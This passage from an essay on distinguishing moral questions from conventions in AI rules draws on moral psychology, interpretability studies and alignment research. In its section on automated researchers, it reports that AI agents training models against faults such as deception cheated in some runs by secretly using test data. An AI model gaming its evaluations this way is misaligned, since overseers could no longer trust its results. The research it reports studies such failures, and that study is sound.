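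Deflection is the hardest to prove because doing so requires evidence of what someone knew. Meta's reply that the examples were "inconsistent with our policies" comes closest in the table. But the court filing doesn't show that the spokesman knew of his colleagues' objections, and he also condemned the conversations themselves.

Several causes can operate in one company at once, and none of them determines whether a rule wrongs anybody. They matter because they need different remedies. An explanation may be enough for someone who is confused, and an administrator may welcome a better place to draw the line. If a company is deflecting, outsiders may need the power to demand its documents.

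### How children sort rules

Explaining the mistake will help only if people can recognise a moral question once they look at it. In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing whether children can do this. Researchers using his method describe a misdeed and ask whether it would still be wrong if the teacher had no rule against it, or if it happened at another school. A child who thinks that hitting would still be wrong, but that calling the teacher by her first name would not, is treating the rule against hitting as moral and the rule about names as conventional.

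Nucci and Turiel (1976), in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, tried this with real events. In ten preschools, one researcher recorded misdeeds among children aged three to five while another interviewed a child who had seen each one. A judge who didn't know the hypothesis classified each event from a written description. In the early results, the judge and the children agreed on 43 of 46 events. The published study, Nucci and Turiel (1978), *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children*, reported 83% agreement. At the first four schools, adults responded to moral and conventional misdeeds with about equal intensity, so the children weren't simply learning which rules made teachers angrier. But children, usually the victims, responded to 82.5% of the moral misdeeds and hardly ever to the conventional ones.

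*How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* reports that more than 100 studies have since supported the finding that preschoolers make moral judgements of this kind. There is also some physical evidence. In *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020) showed 66 young children and 64 students a video of someone either breaking a moral norm, such as by destroying another person's artwork, or playing a game wrongly. In every age group, participants' pupils responded differently to the two kinds of violation.

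The results are less clear across cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes a study in which orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, judged it a serious moral wrong for a widow to eat fish. Turiel and his colleagues replied that these people did see a harm, because they believed fish would arouse the widow and lead her to offend her husband's spirit. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt then asked people in Brazil and Philadelphia about acts such as eating the family dog after a car had killed it, and whether anyone was hurt. Poorer participants were more likely than richer ones to treat such acts as moral wrongs. The entry concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether Turiel's account, which ties morality to harm, justice and rights, holds across cultures.

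It also points out that these experiments identify which judgements people treat as moral, but don't show whether those judgements are correct. If someone feels strongly that erotica is wrong whatever the law says, that belief is a moral one, but it doesn't show that erotica harms anyone.

### Harm that an authority permits

Much of the early research used playground harms, such as pushing a child off a swing. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), Kelly, Stich and colleagues asked 1,635 adults online about a wider range of harms. Each person read two versions of one scenario. For example, a teacher spanks a disruptive pupil, which the law and her principal forbid in one version and allow in the other. The table shows how many people said each act was OK.

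| Act | When not prohibited | When prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees in a mock interrogation | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Custom also affected people's judgments. Many people judged it acceptable to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago, when this was common practice, but not in 2004. The difference for slavery was much smaller, with 11% judging it acceptable in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% in the American South.

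These results show that many adults change their verdict on a harmful act when an authority permits it. But majorities condemned four of the six acts even when nobody had prohibited them, so the results don't show that most people have no moral views of their own. The design is also ambiguous, because a sergeant who abuses trainees after being ordered to stop has disobeyed an order as well as hurt someone, and some participants may have been objecting to the disobedience.

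Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009) ran a modified version that also took account of people's explanations. They concluded that people do judge harm to be wrong regardless of authority when it involves injustice or violates someone's rights. Stich, Fessler and Kelly answered their criticisms in *On the Morality of Harm*. In *Confounds in Moral/Conventional Studies*, Quintelier and Fessler reported that the 2007 result held up in a 2012 experiment designed to remove flaws that a critic had identified.

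Fessler and others then asked people in seven societies, including Californians and villagers in Bolivia and Fiji, about plainly unjust acts such as rape and unprovoked wife-beating. Piazza and Sousa (2016) reanalysed the answers in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*. When people who had called an act bad were told that an authority approved of it, they still called it bad in 86% to 98% of cases, depending on the society. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* that the authority's approval did have an effect, because more than four times as many people softened their condemnation as hardened it.

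A later study illustrates how both claims can be true. Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (*Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, 2022) interviewed 69 people in Los Angeles and 52 in Seoul about six unjust acts. On a scale where 1 meant extremely bad and 5 meant neutral, the average rating rose from 1.98 to 2.43 in Los Angeles and from 2.01 to 2.38 in Seoul when community leaders said the act was not bad. On average, people judged the acts a little less harshly but still thought they were wrong.

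Authority seems to matter more when a harm is meant to achieve something. In *Authority dependence and judgments of utilitarian harm*, Piazza, Sousa and Holbrook (2013) asked people about physical abuse in an interrogation that might yield information about future terrorist attacks. Whether the military had prescribed or prohibited the abuse significantly affected people's judgements, but the effect disappeared when the benefit was certain. They found the same when an expert committee ruled on harming chimpanzees for medical research.

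Many AI rules resemble these last cases, because their benefits are forecasts and an official or an expert has approved the risk. None of these experiments used an AI rule, so the comparison is an inference. But it suggests that people can trust their intuition about a chatbot that flirts with a child more than their intuition about an approved definition of catastrophe. As an easy precaution, reviewers could judge a proposed rule before learning who has approved it.

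### Whether language models can sort rules

Companies increasingly use language models to apply written policies, so it matters whether models can also tell moral questions from conventions. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested 14 models whose internal workings can be inspected. They used 227 pairs of short phrases that differed in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally, some differed in manners, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence, and some involved no judgement of anyone's conduct. Five people who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs.

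The researchers looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They copied a head's output from one phrase of a pair to the other and measured how much the model's answer changed. In each model, the ten heads they had selected for moral judgements were just as important for the other standards. These heads' share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other normative pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't.

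The models could still tell the standards apart. After five examples, they matched the human label for 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with about 20% for random guessing among the five standards. So a model can use much the same internal processing to condemn a theft and a rude remark while also containing information about which standard each one violates.

This is encouraging but limited. The largest model had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), far fewer than leading systems have, and only 22 of the pairs were about etiquette. Liga and colleagues also didn't ask Turiel's question, whether a theft would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. A model could label theft a moral matter and still stop labeling it wrong when a company's policy permits it.

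A direct test would show a model the same chatbot reply under two policies, one permitting it and one prohibiting it. The replies should be new, because a model may have read the published scenarios during training. The question would need careful wording, because changing the policy should change the model's answer about whether the reply breaks the policy, but not about whether the reply wrongs the user.

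## How each mistake misdirects research

A test like that would take a few researchers a month or two, which they could spend on something else. People who work on what AI should value have more questions than they can study. They can study a question now, leave it to later researchers with better AI help, or let the public settle it through a process such as a vote or a citizens' panel.

A company building a tool for parents might have to decide how much of a 16-year-old girl's chatbot conversations to show them. The choice of icon for a private chat is a convention, since any icon would do once users knew it. Whether the girl is entitled to keep a conversation about her sexuality from her parents is a substantive moral question. The company could interview families and look at what school counsellors owe their pupils, postpone the question for five years, or ask a panel of parents and teenagers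 to vote.

### Narrow and ambitious alignment

The case for postponing moral questions often relies on distinguishing narrow alignment, which means getting AI to do what its users intend, from ambitious alignment, which means getting it to act on the right values. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes versions of both in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. A narrowly aligned assistant learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone, while an ambitiously aligned one would know her long-term preferences well enough to keep pursuing them after her death.

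Christiano's ambitious version concerns the user's values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) makes a similar distinction for society as a whole. In the minimalist view, developers should tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, while in the maximalist view they should align it with the correct or best scheme.

Christiano thinks the ambitious aim is very hard because people are unsure and inconsistent about how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, among other things. He expects narrow alignment to achieve more than it first appears to. Assistants that reliably did what people wanted could help them stay in control of AI and correct mistakes in their own reasoning, so they could return to the hard questions with better tools.

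Narrow alignment, which aims only to carry out users' intentions, doesn't remove the moral question about the teenager's chats. She and her parents are all users, and they intend different things, so the developer still has to decide whose intentions count.

Gabriel also doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that developers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise reward, which resembles the utilitarian view that the right act produces the most happiness. Rights rule out some acts even when they would do more good overall, and Gabriel thought it might be hard to guarantee that a system built to maximise would respect rights. Part of this argument is dated, because developers now train chatbots on written principles and can rewrite them. But today's training methods may still make some values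 easier than others to add later.

### What each error costs

If the company makes the first error, it might show parents everything because a competitor does, and consider the matter settled. Nobody studies the question, while schools recommend the tool, other companies copy it, and parents come to rely on it. If a researcher finds three years later that teenagers have stopped asking chatbots about abuse at home, the rule will be much harder to change than it would have been before the launch. Similarly, New York copied the definition of catastrophe in California's frontier AI law, so removing the single-incident rule from that definition now takes two legislatures.

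If the company makes the reverse error, it might spend a year researching the correct icon for a private chat. It would waste the researchers' salaries and lose the other work they would have done. Meanwhile, apps would go on using different icons, and some teenagers would mistake a chat their parents can read for a private one. Real examples of this error are harder to find than examples of the first, perhaps because people harmed by a pointless study rarely complain.

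### A model with invented numbers

Researchers often can't tell at the start whether a question is a substantive moral one or a matter of convention. A simple model can show when a study is worth its cost despite this uncertainty. Its numbers are invented and measure losses and costs in the same arbitrary unit.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a question is substantive. If it is, settling it wrongly would cause a loss of 100, and research has a 0.2 chance of averting that loss. The expected value of the research is

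0.3 × 100 × 0.2 = 6.

The effort and delay add up to 5, so the research is only just worth doing. If its chance of averting the loss were 0.05, it would be worth 1.5 and wouldn't justify the effort and delay. That chance depends on the quality of the work and on whether the company would act on the findings.

If researchers studied ten such questions, about seven would turn out to be conventions. The ten studies would cost 50 and avert an expected loss of 60, so a research programme can be worthwhile even if most of its studies go to questions with no answer to find. If researchers could first sort the ten questions at a cost of 0.5 each and reliably identify the three substantive ones, they would spend 5 on sorting and 15 on research, and still avert an expected loss of 60. The net gain would rise from 10 to 40. No test is that reliable, and the substitution test sometimes gives no clear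 answer, but even rough sorting could save a lot of wasted work.

Now suppose that in a few years, AI help will cut the cost of a study from 5 to 1. But the rule may be impossible to change by then, in which case nobody will pay for the later study. The company can wait, or it can study the question now and try again later if the first study fails. The table shows the expected net value of each choice, first if later research is only cheaper, and then if it is also twice as likely to avert the loss.

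| Chance that nobody can change the rule later | Cheaper later: wait | Cheaper later: study now and later | Cheaper and better later: wait | Cheaper and better later: study now and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 4.4 | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Studying now has a net value of 1. If later research is only cheaper, adding a study now is worthwhile once the chance of being stuck with the rule exceeds about 17%. If later research is also twice as likely to succeed, that chance has to exceed about 58%. So the case for waiting depends heavily on whether AI will make moral research more likely to succeed, not just cheaper. It also depends on the stakes, since with a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, studying the question both now and later is better than waiting at every level of risk.

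The model assumes that a failed first study doesn't affect the second one's chances. It also leaves out any harm the rule does while everyone waits, and counting that harm would favour starting now.

### Three ways to handle a moral disagreement

Letting the public decide the question might seem to make research unnecessary. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) considers how an AI system should handle disagreements among the people it makes decisions about. The people who write the system's rules have the same options.

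Some disagreements are about facts, such as whether parental monitoring reduces self-harm, and evidence can settle those. Others are clashes of preference, as when one parent wants a weekly email and another wants an app, and those call for a compromise. Whether a 16-year-old is entitled to privacy is a moral disagreement, and Robinson describes three ways of handling one:

- A moral solution applies a moral theory or principle, mostly without regard to who disagrees about what. The company might decide that a child's interests outrank her parents' wishes.
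- A compromise solution feeds people's views into a procedure for reaching a fair or acceptable result. The company might hold a vote, or let parents see the topics of conversations but not the words.
- An epistemic solution treats the disagreement as evidence about which answer is true, and often hedges between the possibilities.

One way to hedge is to choose the option with the best expected moral value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the girl has a right to privacy. Violating that right would be a wrong of size 10, while keeping everything from her parents for no good reason would be a wrong of size 4. Showing them everything then has an expected wrong of 5, and showing them nothing has an expected wrong of 2, so the company should choose privacy.

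Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest, because they either pick a contested theory or need an agreement that may not exist. She finds that neither of the other two, epistemic solutions and compromises, is generally better. She advises minimising moral risk, meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong and what would be lost as a result. A compromise based on people's Amazon purchases might be much riskier than an epistemic approach based on the views of moral philosophers, but a compromise based on better information about what people think could be safer.

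She also observes that compromise solutions are the most popular among AI researchers, and suggests that this is partly because people often treat moral disagreement as a kind of preference disagreement. Researchers who do this make the first error about their own subject.

But putting a moral question to a vote isn't always an error. The people who will live under a rule may be owed a say in it, which is itself a moral reason for compromise. Gabriel argues that theorists' main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true ones. The company makes the first error if it believes the panel's vote has made its answer correct, because it then has no reason to study the question further. The panel would also probably decide better if someone first found out how each rule affects teenagers.

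### Where a list of open problems puts values

People who draw up research agendas can encourage the first error through the categories they use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list unsolved problems at each stage of managing AI risk and suggest who should work on them. Because different kinds of problem call for different responses, they sort the problems into three types:

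- Experts lack scientific or technical consensus.
- Practice in frontier AI conflicts with established methods of risk management or challenges them.
- Organisations fail to put something into practice despite apparent consensus.

None of these types fits a disagreement about values. The review discusses which human values AI should follow, and notes that profit motives and the limited diversity of companies' staff may skew the choice. It also cites critics who say that technical methods for balancing competing views amount to "pluralism washing". The open problem it draws from this discussion is how to write objectives for AI systems that minimise harm to society in many situations without creating perverse incentives for institutions. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a failure of implementation, although they have just described disagreement about what the objectives should be.

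They class the question of how to judge a system's total risk as a conflict with established methods. But adding up different kinds of harm requires deciding how a breach of privacy compares with a death, and better technique can't settle that.

The review covers the processes and techniques that organisations should use, and it doesn't claim to be exhaustive. It also assigns the problem about objectives partly to researchers in ethics and political philosophy, but a funder who read only the problem's type might miss this and pay for software and staff training. Adding a fourth type, for disagreements about values, would direct some of the money to moral argument and to fair ways of reaching a decision.

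### What AI researchers do well so far

The best evidence that AI can help comes from problems people already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five AI agents tried to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small language models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, checked its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

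Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. Running five agents for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, cost at most $960 in model use, not counting the hardware for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The team also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for instance by secretly using test data, and excluded those runs.

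People chose the faults and the tests. One fault was "privacy violation", which meant revealing or acting on personal information when the model should not. The agents could train a model to stay within that limit, but somebody first had to decide where the limit was. The disagreement over the teenager's chats is about where it should be.

AI models have done much worse at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. They used the confident judgements to build a test in which a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred from each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Guessing would score 50%, and the margin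 of error was about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness on a larger scale. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on what scientists had published by 2025, and the benchmark compared these with the work that human researchers published in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely the specific approaches people pursued. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success.

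Neither test covered moral questions, so they are only indirect evidence about moral research. Both use human researchers at least partly as the standard, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. For now, there is good evidence that later research will be cheaper where people can measure success, but little that it will be better where they can't.

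### Whether moral questions can wait

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks AIs will probably get closer than humans even if they don't find them. Philosophy needs few physical experiments, so progress could be fast once the models are good enough. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models above most undergraduates and below PhD students.

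One idea in the essay is for human philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning and use the grades to train better ones, which would then grade the next generation. This could work because recognising good philosophy is usually easier than producing it. But each judge has to recognise work that is better than its own, and results from Baig and colleagues suggest that current models may be poor judges of proposals even in a field where they can do useful research.

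The essay also describes a plan by Carl Shulman, who studies advanced AI. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, see which did best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask those systems moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that moral knowledge may require the right starting intuitions, and that success in physics wouldn't show whether a system had them.

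Other writers fear that people will build philosophical mistakes into AI, or into institutions that depend on it, before any such help arrives. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them, so developers can't simply keep AI away from philosophy until people are ready. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. An assistant that faithfully served slaveholders, for example, would have made slavery harder to end. If they are right, narrow alignment is a risky way to gain time for philosophy.

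In a discussion of *the argument from philosophical difficulty*, Wei Dai defends the related view that AI help may lead people confidently to the wrong answer if they can't tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. A reader objected that a fairly good future might need only rough answers, even if the best possible future needs exact ones. Dai accepted that there was a significant chance people would get lucky.

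Both sides agree that the questions are hard. Difficulty makes a study now less likely to succeed, which favours waiting, but it also makes a rule adopted without study more likely to be wrong. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it is good to create more happy people, and another year of work might have only a small chance of changing what any developer does. The question about the teenager's chats is much narrower. A few months of interviews and argument could show who would be wronged under each rule, and the company is about to launch its tool, so it should study the question now.

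If a question has to wait, the people responsible can at least make the rule easier to change. In the model where later research is only cheaper, cutting the chance of being stuck with a rule from 50% to 10% raises the value of waiting from 2.5 to 4.5, so a review date that achieved this would be worth having if it cost less than 2. The company could also start with the option that is easier to reverse, showing parents only topics and urgent warnings for the first year. It can show them more later, but it can't make them forget what they have read.
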